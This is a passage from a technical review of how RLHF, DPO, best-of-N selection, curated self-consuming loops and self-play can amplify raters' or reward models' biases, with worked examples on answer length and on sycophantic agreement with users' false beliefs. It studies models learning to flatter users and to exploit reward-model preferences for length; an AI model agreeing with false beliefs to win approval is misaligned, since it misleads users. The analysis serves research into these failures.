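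To see how lopsided real reference policies are, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF data. They sampled two answers to each prompt and divided the reference policy's probability of the first by the sum of its probabilities for the two. These ratios clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. After standard RLHF, the divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's split was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, where zero means the splits match.

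This is good evidence that reference policies assign very different probabilities to individual answers, but weaker evidence that minority tastes vanish. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, or piece of a word. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest that differences in length may explain the bunching. A reference policy could write long and short answers equally often and still assign very different probabilities to a particular long answer and a particular short one. To tell whether a kind of answer has collapsed, researchers would need to add up the probabilities of all answers of that kind, or count how often it appears in samples.

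### When training raises a feature and when it lowers it

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and two answers that share a feature may have very different rewards. Shapira and colleagues handle this with a general result about any feature g, which could be agreement with a false belief, length or anything else measurable. They write β for the inverse of the penalty weight. In the notation used here, their theorem is

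change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, calculated over the reference policy's answers. The result follows directly from the formula for the optimal policy. The average of g after training is a weighted average with weights exp(r/β), and a weighted average exceeds the plain one exactly when the weights tend to be larger where g is larger.

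For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the result becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the feature's frequency before training, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature, and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. Training multiplies the feature's odds by m₁/m₀, so the feature becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀ and less common if m₁ is smaller.

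The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference policy is undecided and zero when it is certain. A model that never agrees with a particular false belief has no agreeing answers for training to promote. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge effectively escapes the amplification. But near-certainty protects a model only if the reward gap is small relative to β. If m₁/m₀ is 7.4, as in the 55% example, a behaviour that starts at 1% rises to 7%, a gain of 6 percentage points compared with 38 from an even start. An 80% preference at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about a million, which would raise the same behaviour from 1% to over 99.9%.

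When β is large, optimisation is weak and the exponential is nearly linear, so the change is approximately p(1 − p) × reward gap / β. For the 55% preference with β = 1 and an even start, this gives 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percentage points, which matches the exact answer. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives 50 points, while the exact answer is 38. The average reward gap therefore predicts the effect of training well when optimisation is weak, but less accurately at the settings developers use.

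### From the labels to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from the raters' bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues measure this bias over mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because only these pairs can be used to tell whether raters favour agreement. Their measure is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, each pair's log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the average over all mixed pairs is exactly the reward gap. A positive average then means that gentle training increases agreement with false beliefs.

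If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, the reward gap can fall below the mixed-pair average, but Shapira and colleagues prove a limit on how far. When all actual and predicted preferences lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are wrong by one percentage point on average, the gap is at most 0.11 below the mixed-pair average. A measured bias of 0.20 then still guarantees a positive gap, but it would not if the average error were two points.

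In a constructed example of this failure, answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters choose d over c 94% of the time, c over b 64% of the time and b over d 98% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, raters favour agreement by 0.32 on average, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favour correction by 0.07. This discrepancy is purely reward-model error, since it would remain with unlimited labels and a model of unlimited size.

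### Why a majority is not enough

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, raters can choose the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs while corrections have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so absurd that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 57% of mixed pairs. If a correction's reward is set to zero, the plausible answers have a reward of 0.41 and the absurd ones −9.2, so agreeing answers average −0.08, slightly below a correction.

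When the average gap is negative, very gentle training reduces agreement, because it removes the absurd answers faster than it promotes the plausible ones. But stronger training, at β = 0.1, removes almost all the absurd answers and multiplies the plausible ones, raising agreement from 50% to 98%. In this example, agreement falls only if β is above about 26, which is hundreds of times larger than the usual values. Rare but intense dislike of some agreeing answers is therefore weak protection in practice.

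A few corrections that raters like intensely protect much better against rising agreement. The exponential weight depends heavily on the highest rewards, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few outstanding answers in one group can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose agreeing answers have a reward of 0.2 and ordinary corrections have 0, but one correction in a hundred is clear and tactful enough to earn 1.2. Raters still choose agreement in 55% of mixed pairs. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 54%. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, the policy shifts towards the outstanding corrections and agreement falls to about 0.5%.

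The same 55% preference can therefore lead to 88% agreement or to almost none, depending on the best answers available on each side. An average preference rate, like most measurements of rater bias, doesn't include information about those answers.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats N − 1 independent rivals with probability U^(N−1), and Shapira and colleagues show that

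change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

The formula is exact for best-of-N and doesn't assume that any training has converged. It uses ranks instead of rewards, so the size of a reward gap matters only if it changes the order of the answers. If answers differed only in length, even a tiny bonus for length would rank every long answer above every short one. If half the answers were long, best-of-2 would then return a long answer 75% of the time, and best-of-10 99.9% of the time.

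Differences in other qualities weaken this effect considerably. If the rewards for those qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independent of length, and long answers get a bonus of 0.2, best-of-10 returns a long answer about 58% of the time and best-of-100 about 62%, because the top-scoring answer usually scores well for other reasons. KL-penalised training at its exact optimum with β = 0.1 would still give 88%, since independent qualities multiply the weights of long and short answers equally. But that optimum would also raise the other qualities by ten standard deviations, far beyond anything the reference policy is likely to write. When a reward has many components, real training is likely to stop finding better answers long before the share of long answers reaches the calculated figure.

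### A test with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions from existing benchmarks. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models then scored the answers. These had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

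The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer, and it was similar across the benchmarks and the three reward models, so the larger reward models were no better.

They then divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. Drawing more candidates made the selected answer agree with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

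This confirms the predicted direction, though the test is easier to pass than it may sound, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The result does show that the sign of the gap carried over to answers from another model, which was not instructed to agree or to correct. Shapira and colleagues also compared that model with a PPO-trained version, which agreed with false beliefs more often over the full set of prompts.

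Some of the reward gaps may come from tone, because the instructions to agree also produced a more encouraging and less hedged style, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. Reward-model scores also don't distinguish between raters wanting agreement and models learning the raters' preferences badly. Telling these apart would require human choices on the same pairs.

The results are evidence against the claim that preference training always amplifies sycophancy. On 60% to 70% of these prompts, the average reward favoured correction, and stronger selection made the answers more truthful. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to choose a correction over a persuasive falsehood. But an average over prompts can hide a serious problem on some of them. Total sycophancy can rise even if most prompts improve, depending on how large the reward gaps are and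 whether they occur where the model was initially undecided. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that would stop the increase on the affected prompts.

### Features that accompany a favoured one

The covariance result applies to every feature of an answer, including those that raters ignore. Suppose raters prefer long answers 55% to 45% and don't care about bullet points. Half of the reference policy's answers are long, and bullets appear in 70% of the long answers but only 30% of the short ones. Training at β = 0.1 raises the share of long answers from 50% to 88%. Bullets don't affect the reward, so they still appear in 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones, but the share of all answers with bullets rises from 50% to 65%.

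The reward model here gives no credit for bullets, so new labels contain no error for it to correct, unlike the case in which a reward model credits bullets by mistake. The adjusted figures in studies of rater bias can therefore mislead anyone predicting how often a feature will appear after training. Raters in this example would choose the bulleted answer in 52% of ordinary pairs and in exactly 50% of pairs matched for length. The matched figure correctly describes their taste, but someone relying on it would expect no change in the number of bullets.

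A feature can spread even if people mildly dislike it. If raters in the same example chose the bulleted version of an otherwise identical answer just under 49% of the time, bullets would still rise from 50% to 53%. Jargon may spread this way, given the contrast Bharadwaj and colleagues found between rewritten and ordinary answers.

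## When the effect compounds over rounds and when it stays bounded

One round of training at β = 0.1 turns a 55% preference for long answers into a model that writes them 88% of the time. If the developers then collect new labels on that model's answers and train again in the same way, the share of long answers may stay at 88% however many times they repeat this, or it may pass 98% in the second round. The outcome depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

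### Fixed and moving references

When the same raters label new pairs, they still prefer the longer answer 55% of the time, so the new reward model again scores it 0.20 higher, no matter how common long answers have become.

If the reference policy stays fixed, the second round has the same rewards, β and reference policy as the first, so the optimal policy is also the same. Training may start from the 88% model, but that affects only the route to the optimum. The share stays at 88% as long as the raters don't change.

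With a moving reference, the 88% model takes the original model's place in the formula, and training multiplies its odds by 7.4 again. The exponents add, so that

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(n/β).

Starting from an even split at β = 0.1, the share of long answers rises to about 88% after one round, 98.2% after two and 99.8% after three. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it ignores all movement before the current round. The second round raises the divergence from the original model from 0.33 to 0.60, but the penalty counts only the divergence from the first round's model, which is 0.07.

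The general result comes from work on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that if every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to the base policy times exp(t × r/β). Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, reach the same form for rewards that come from an automatic checker, such as a program that tests code. So n rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/n, and ten cautious rounds at β = 1 end at the same 88% as one round at β = 0.1. A published β is therefore little guide to the strength of optimisation unless the developers also report how often they reset the reference.

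Huang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference. They cite a finding from work on ProRL, a training method for reasoning models, that a penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate training and slow it down. Resetting lets the policy keep improving under a strong penalty, which also makes each round easier to solve. This is a good argument when the reward is right, but if the reward includes a bonus of 0.20 for length, resetting also removes the fixed reference that was holding length at 88%.

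Resets are common in preference training too. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the usual form of iterative DPO as using each round's policy as the next round's reference, and warns that errors from noisy preferences can carry over into later rounds and grow.

Random noise accumulates more slowly than a shared lean. Suppose raters have no lean and each round includes 1,000 new comparisons between a long answer and a short one. Chance gives the estimated reward gap a typical error of 0.063, which training at β = 0.1 turns into 0.63 in the policy's log-odds. Over nine rounds these errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 1.9, while a shared lean of 0.20 in the reward gap would add 18. An error of 1.9 is still enough to move the policy from an even split to 87% long answers or 87% short ones. With a fixed reference and a reward model trained on all the labels so far, the typical error after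 nine rounds would be about 0.21.

Developers can also penalise departures from both the original model and the latest one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives an update of this kind, in which the next policy is a weighted blend of the two, multiplied by an exponential of the reward. For two kinds of answer with fixed rewards, each round moves the log-odds the same fraction of the remaining distance to the one-round optimum. If the fraction is a quarter and the optimum is 88%, a share that starts at 50% rises to 62%, 71% and 76% in the first three rounds and levels off at 88%. The bias stays bounded, even though each policy builds on the last, because part of the penalty still refers to the original model.

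### Training on people's picks

A loop can amplify a preference without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In curation, the next model learns to imitate the outputs that people picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the main theory of this process. One of its examples is JourneyDB, a dataset of images that Midjourney users selected from sets of four.

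In their model, the generator draws K independent outputs, and a person picks output k with probability

exp(r_k) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)).

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. The next generator reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, so each output's probability is multiplied by K times its average chance of being picked. This factor cannot exceed K, so small choice sets limit the change. As K grows, the factor approaches exp(r) divided by the average of exp(r), which matches one round of KL-penalised training at β = 1. In that limit, t rounds are equivalent to one round of RLHF at β = 1/t. Curation alone therefore acts like KL-penalised training with a moving reference, even though nobody sets a penalty.

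The case of two candidates needs only simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of long outputs and q the share of people who prefer a long output to a short one. Two random candidates are both long with probability p², and then the pick is long whatever the person prefers. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the pick is long with probability q. Adding these gives

new share = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

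With q = 0.55 and a starting share of 50%, the share rises to 52.5% after one round and 55.0% after two. It passes 88% in the 20th round and 95% in the 29th. Reaching 95% takes about 20 rounds with four candidates, as on Midjourney, and 15 with a very large number.

Growth is slow when the feature is very rare or very common, because most pairs then contain two outputs of the same kind. A feature that starts at 1% gains a tenth of a percentage point in the first round and needs about 48 rounds to reach 50%. How long this takes depends on the length of a round. Twenty-nine daily updates take a month, but 29 generations of large models, each trained on a fresh copy of the web, would take decades.

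Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern, in which the growth of the reward depends on its variance:

next average of exp(r) ≥ current average of exp(r) + ((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max).

Here r_max is the highest reward among the outputs the first model can produce. The result is a lower bound and concerns exp(r) rather than r, although it is often shortened to "expected reward grows in proportion to its variance". In the two-candidate example, the bound is about 91% of the actual growth. Growth stops only when every remaining output has the same reward.

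### Where a curated loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the first model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to only those outputs, in the same proportions to each other as at the start. The loop can't add a better output that the first model never produced, and it doesn't reduce variety among outputs that people like equally.

Because the end point depends on the very best outputs, a feature can grow for several rounds and then disappear. In the earlier example, raters mildly prefer agreement with a false belief to an ordinary correction, but one correction in a hundred earns a much higher reward than either. With very large choice sets, agreement rises from 50% to 54% after one round and 58% after two, then falls to 50% after four and 19% after six. A study that stopped after two rounds would report that training amplifies agreement,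 even though further rounds would eliminate it.

If raters have only a mild preference for length and nothing else distinguishes the answers, no such reversal occurs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that each round of curation multiplies the odds of a lower-reward output, relative to a higher-reward one, by at most a fixed factor below 1, so the lower-reward output's share eventually shrinks towards zero, however small the reward difference. The paper mainly studies raters whose preferences drift towards the model's output, and this drift can lock in an early leader even more firmly.

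If the 55% comes from a split population, in which the other 45% of users never want long answers, the loop still ends with only long ones. *The Alignment Game* (2025) examines repeated curation by two parties with different preferences. It proves that no such process can simultaneously preserve variety where the parties disagree, give both equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting distribution.

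Several models may also learn from each other's curated outputs. In that setting, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that stronger curation doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to its own users' preferences, because each model also learns from what other models' users selected.

### Mixing in reference data

If each new model also trains on data that the loop hasn't changed, such as human writing from before the first round, a curated loop no longer runs to the extreme. Suppose half of every training set is reference data in which 50% of the answers are long, and the other half consists of picks from pairs. The new share of long answers is then the average of 50% and p + 0.1p(1 − p), where p is the previous share. Starting from 50%, the share rises to 51.3%, then 51.9%, and settles near 52.5%, where the raters' preference for long answers balances the effect of the reference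 data.

More generally, if m is the reference fraction and p_ref is the feature's share within it, the loop settles where

p = p_ref + ((1 − m)/m) × (2q − 1) × p(1 − p).

For two kinds of output and unchanging raters, this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1 for any positive m, provided both kinds occur in the reference data. But a small reference fraction gives little protection. The share of long answers settles at 69% with 10% reference data and at 95% with 1%.

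The table compares the set-ups for q = 55% and an even start.

| Set-up | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed reference, β = 0.1 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Moving reference, β = 0.1 | 88% | 98.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9999% | 100% |
| Moving reference, β = 1 | 55% | 60% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| Penalty towards both models, optimum 88% | 62% | 71% | 76% | 87% | 88% |
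| Picks from pairs only | 52.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 73% | 100% |
| Half picks, half reference data | 51.3% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Reference data and a KL penalty both tie the model to a starting point, but only reference data guarantees a minimum share of short answers. If half the data is reference data, at least a quarter of the answers will be short even if every rater always picks the long one. Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward gap can make short answers arbitrarily rare.

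The published guarantees are much looser than these calculations. Ferbach and colleagues bound the divergence from the reference by −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), where λ is the ratio of curated to reference data. For pairs (K = 2), the bound applies only when picks make up less than half of the training set. When they make up a third, the bound is 0.69, which is the divergence between a model that writes only long answers and one that is evenly split. A model that writes only long answers would therefore satisfy the bound, while the two-candidate formula gives a long-answer share of 51.2%.

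All of this requires the reference data to stay the same. If developers collect new "human" data from a web that already contains earlier models' outputs, p_ref rises along with p and the bound moves.

### Experiments on small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They started with an image generator trained on its 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, simulated choices reduced these to 2,500, and the generator trained on those. A separate classifier, correct on 92% of test images, provided the rewards that determined the choices.

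In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Within ten rounds, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes. This confirms the predicted direction, but the preference was far from slight, since a clear airplane would beat a clear non-airplane in more than 99% of pairs.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of rater bias. The reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess, regardless of which class it guessed. The ten classes still became steadily more unequal, and three independent runs gave similar results. The classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others, so choosing confident images also meant choosing some classes more often, much as choosing long answers also means choosing more bullet points. With this multiplier, a confidence advantage of only 0.013 is enough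 for an image to win 55% of pairs.

A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images worsened sharply during this run, but the researchers attribute most of that to the unequal class proportions. Individual images scored as more realistic on another measure, so someone checking them one at a time might have seen progress while the range of subjects narrowed.

The last experiment kept the confidence reward but mixed two parts real photographs with one part curated images. The average reward rose before levelling off, and the classes stayed in roughly equal proportion. These experiments are too small to show how fast a language model would change, and they don't simulate raters getting tired or changing their minds.

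### Self-play and preference games

Some training methods use no reward scores and work directly with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game in which two policies each give an answer and the payoff is the probability of being preferred. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can gain by changing alone.

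Without a KL penalty, a 55% preference for long answers leads both policies in this game to write only long answers. If one policy writes long answers with frequency a and its opponent with frequency b, the first policy wins with probability 0.5 + 0.05(a − b). Each policy therefore does better by writing long answers more often, whatever its opponent does. Any majority preference has the same effect, as it does under unpenalised reward maximisation.

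The result holds for any number of answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when one answer beats every other by majority vote, the only equilibrium is to always give that answer. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that this holds for many ways of turning preference probabilities into payoffs.

The equilibrium stays mixed when majorities form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of people, in which the second answer beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each by about two to one. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, maximising a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty produces the first answer every time. The game's equilibrium produces the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, respectively.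 Game-theoretic training can therefore preserve variety that reward maximisation would remove, but a simple shared lean towards length creates no cycle, so the minority's preference is not protected in that case.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), approaches the unpenalised equilibrium in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other answers. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of η times its win rate. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as Nash learning with the current policy as the reference policy, so the reference changes each round.

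The parameter η corresponds to 1/β. A long answer's win rate is always 0.05 higher than a short one's, so each round adds 0.05η to the log-odds of a long answer. At η = 10 (β = 0.1), the share of long answers rises from 50% to 62%, 73% and 82% over the first three rounds and passes 95% in the sixth. Growth is slower than in ordinary RLHF at the same β only because the method rewards a 0.05 difference in win rate instead of a 0.20 difference in log-odds. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the preference margin for how similar two answers are in meaning. This might weaken a preference for one wording over another, but it isn't designed to detect shared bias.

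Restoring a KL penalty towards a fixed model keeps the effect bounded. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalised game has a single equilibrium. With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference, 62% of answers at that equilibrium are long, however many rounds the players take to reach it.

### Where the calculations break down

Real training departs from the exact optima, unlimited data and unlimited capacity assumed here, and not always in the direction of less bias.

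Developers usually stop a round before it reaches the optimum. Suppose each round covers half the distance in log-odds. With a fixed reference and training that continues from the last policy, the share of long answers rises to 73%, 82% and 85%, approaching 88%. With a moving reference, where each round adds half of the full step, it rises to 73%, 88% and 95%. Both sequences rise in every round, so growth over two or three rounds is weak evidence of compounding. A longer run would distinguish them, as would restarting each round from the original model. Wolf and colleagues found that divergence from the original model compounded when each round continued from the last policy and used that policy as the reference for its penalty.

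Optimisation can also delay the best answer. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which a common policy-gradient method starts from a model that often gives the best answer, makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then stalls for a very long time. Their proof that resets avoid this requires each round to end close to its exact target, because small errors accumulate. A feature of some merely good answers could therefore dominate for many rounds, even though in theory a better answer eventually wins.

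Having a limited number of labels causes a different problem as the policy comes to produce mostly answers of one length. After three rounds with a moving reference at β = 0.1, only about 5 in 1,000 random pairs contain both a long and a short answer. If the developers train the next reward model only on labels for 1,000 such random pairs, it has about five comparisons to learn about length from, and the short answer will win most of them 41% of the time. The measured preference could then reverse by accident and push the policy back toward short answers. Keeping the earlier labels avoids this, but it also keeps the original bias in the data.

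Finite samples can make the loss of a kind of answer permanent in a curated loop. Shu and colleagues point out that training on stored answers can't restore a kind that is missing from them, however long it continues. If one answer in 3,000 is short, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 72% chance of containing no short ones. A real model would probably still write a short answer occasionally because it generalises from other prompts, but the data would no longer train it to.

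A reward model with limited capacity can make errors that act like rater bias. If it cannot distinguish useful detail from padding, it will make the same mistake after every batch of labels. When the reference model is updated between rounds, that mistake will compound just as a bias shared by the raters does.

The least realistic assumption may be that raters' preference for longer answers never weakens. A rater who picks the longer of two ordinary answers may still reject one ten times as long. Suppose the raters' reward for length rises at first by 0.39 per standard deviation, as in the Arena data, but peaks at one standard deviation above the original average, or about three times the usual length. If the lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one round at β = 0.1 makes the typical answer 2.4 times as long as before. Further rounds don't change this if the reference is fixed,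 but with a moving reference the typical answer grows to 2.6 times its original length after two rounds and 2.8 after three, approaching 3 but never passing it.

In this case further rounds add little excess length, but they keep narrowing the spread of lengths, which falls to 45% of the original after one round and 28% after three. The limit on length also depends on developers continuing to collect labels. A reward model trained only on the first model's answers is trained on few very long ones, so it may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where raters would have objected.

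## Experiments with repeated preference training of language models

Researchers have followed answer length more closely than any other feature through repeated preference training, partly because a program can count the characters in every answer. Their results vary widely. In one experiment the average length nearly tripled in two rounds, and in another it barely changed over four. In most of these experiments a model rather than a person rates the answers, which limits what researchers can learn from them about rater bias.

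### Length growth in iterative DPO

The largest published increase comes from *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which put a 7-billion-parameter model through three rounds of DPO. The first round used answers from an existing dataset. In later rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers and a frozen reward model picked the winner of each pair. Every round started from the previous round's policy and also used it as the reference, so the reference moved from round to round.

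Liu and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts for which GPT-4 Turbo both writes the rival answers and picks the winner. The model's answers averaged 1,376 characters before training and about 5,600 after the third round, nearly three times GPT-4's average. The trained model won 57.6% of comparisons, but only 45.5% after the benchmark adjusted for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, it won 18.1%, while a model trained with ordinary DPO won 22.1%. They found meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning in the long answers.

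In another run they added a length penalty from the second round onwards. DPO normally maximises log σ(β × margin), where the margin measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. With the penalty it maximises

log σ(β × margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)),

with length in tokens and α = 0.02. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the added term is 2, which already corresponds to an 88% chance of winning. Training then has little left to learn from that pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the pair has about seven times as much influence at the start of a round. With this penalty the average length was 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters after the three rounds, and the length-adjusted win rate reached 50.5%.

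Neither run had a penalty in the first round, so the unpenalised model's responses must have grown from roughly 2,060 to 5,600 characters in two rounds. Most models' responses would probably grow more slowly. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran iterative DPO on several starting models and found that stronger ones generally had less trouble with length. Both versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct had severe trouble, and Liu and colleagues' model also descends from Mistral-7B. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), iterative DPO ended at an average length of only 1,709, and a length penalty lowered this only to 1,689.

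### Where the preference for length comes from

Liu and colleagues judged answers with a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, which had learned from GPT-4's rankings, not with human raters. The reward model stayed the same while the policy changed. The growth in answer length to 5,600 characters could therefore come from a preference for length in GPT-4's rankings, or from an error that the reward model makes on answers unlike those it was trained on.

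Results from a single round of DPO on human choices support the second explanation. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, where chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the difference was 8%. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and longer still when β was smaller. On HH-RLHF, the answers had almost doubled in length after a tenth of one pass through the data.

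Park and colleagues then examined DPO's implicit reward, which compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference. This reward hardly depended on length among the answers in the labelled data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation among answers that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that the preference for length appears mainly outside the training data.

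However, part of this correlation comes from how the implicit reward is defined. It sums one term per token, and on a policy's own answers these terms average above zero because their average is the policy's divergence from the reference. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training had taught the policy nothing about length.

The correlation matters when developers use the implicit reward to label new pairs, whatever its origin. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using a method they call DICE. They had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, then paired the answer with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. In UltraFeedback, the dataset the policy was originally trained on, winners and losers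 differed little in length.

DICE corrects this by subtracting a penalty of α for every character, choosing α so that winning and losing answers have about the same average length. After one round of training on these pairs, the policy's answers averaged 2,109 characters, compared with 2,570 without the correction. Doubling α cut the average to 876 and lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 18.9% to 14.4%, so a penalty can easily be too strong.

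Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing half of the new pairs with old ones from UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, the average length was then 2,600 characters, no lower than before. The theory of curated loops, in which reference data keeps a feature within bounds, assumes that the model imitates that data. DPO instead learns from the contrast between a winner and a loser, so if the two are equally long, the pair doesn't move length back towards its old level.

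### Why a policy's own answers make it worse

Shen and colleagues compared training on answers from other models with training on the policy's own answers, using the same reward model to rank both. After one round, the policy's answers averaged 1,623 characters when it trained on other models' answers and 2,198 when it trained on its own. When they split a fixed amount of training data into more rounds, benchmark results improved, but answers also grew significantly longer.

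To explain this, Shen and colleagues hypothesize that two answers from the same model are too alike to rank well. The chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity score of 0.86 when the policy wrote both, and 0.64 when other models did. On this account, DPO has to push apart two answers that barely differ, based on an unreliable ranking. The explanation seems incomplete, because an unreliable ranking would by itself add only random noise, not a push towards longer answers.

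The explanation works better if the reward model also slightly prefers longer answers, because that preference decides more pairs when the answers differ less in other ways. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and long answers get a bonus of 0.20. A long answer then scores higher than a short one 56% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25, it scores higher 71% of the time. This assumes that the answers still differ as much in length, which Shen and colleagues' similarity scores don't establish.

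Iterative DPO can also strengthen a reward model's slight bias while making the labels, before any training on them. People choose an answer with a slightly higher reward only slightly more often, whereas a reward model used as a labeller marks it as preferred every time. Many projects also pair the highest-scoring of several candidates with the lowest-scoring. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, if the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers differ in length, the highest-scoring is the long one about 65% of the time, up from 56% for a random pair.

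As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose changing the DPO loss so that a pair counts for more when the reference policy already favours the winner. They note that this acts partly as a length penalty, because the reference policy usually gives longer answers a lower probability. The correlation between the reference policy's preference for the winner and the difference in length is only moderate, at −0.47.

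### When the model is its own judge

In the experiments so far, the standard of judgement mostly came from outside the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers. They first trained a version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and used it to evaluate answers that people had already ranked. They kept 1,630 evaluations whose scores matched the human rankings, then trained Llama 2 70B on both the human-written answers and these evaluations. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5, on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged the three scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the next model on these pairs with DPO.

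The average answer length on AlpacaEval was 1,092 before the loop, 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. Yuan and colleagues list this growth as a limitation and acknowledge that length may account for some of the rise in the model's win rate, from 9.9% to 20.4%. But the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred each round's model to the one before.

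The model also became a more accurate judge on a fixed set of answers that people had ranked, agreeing with them on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. A developer watching only this figure would have seen no sign of a problem, because the test set didn't contain the new, much longer answers.

Answer lengths in Yuan and colleagues' experiment rose by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. In Liu and colleagues' unpenalised run, they rose by about 50% in the first round and by an average of 65% per round over the next two. A model approaching a fixed limit would normally lengthen its answers by less each round, so these figures fit a moving reference better than a fixed one. They are still weak evidence, because Yuan and colleagues used 75% more pairs in the second round than in the first, and Liu and colleagues used other models' answers in their first round.

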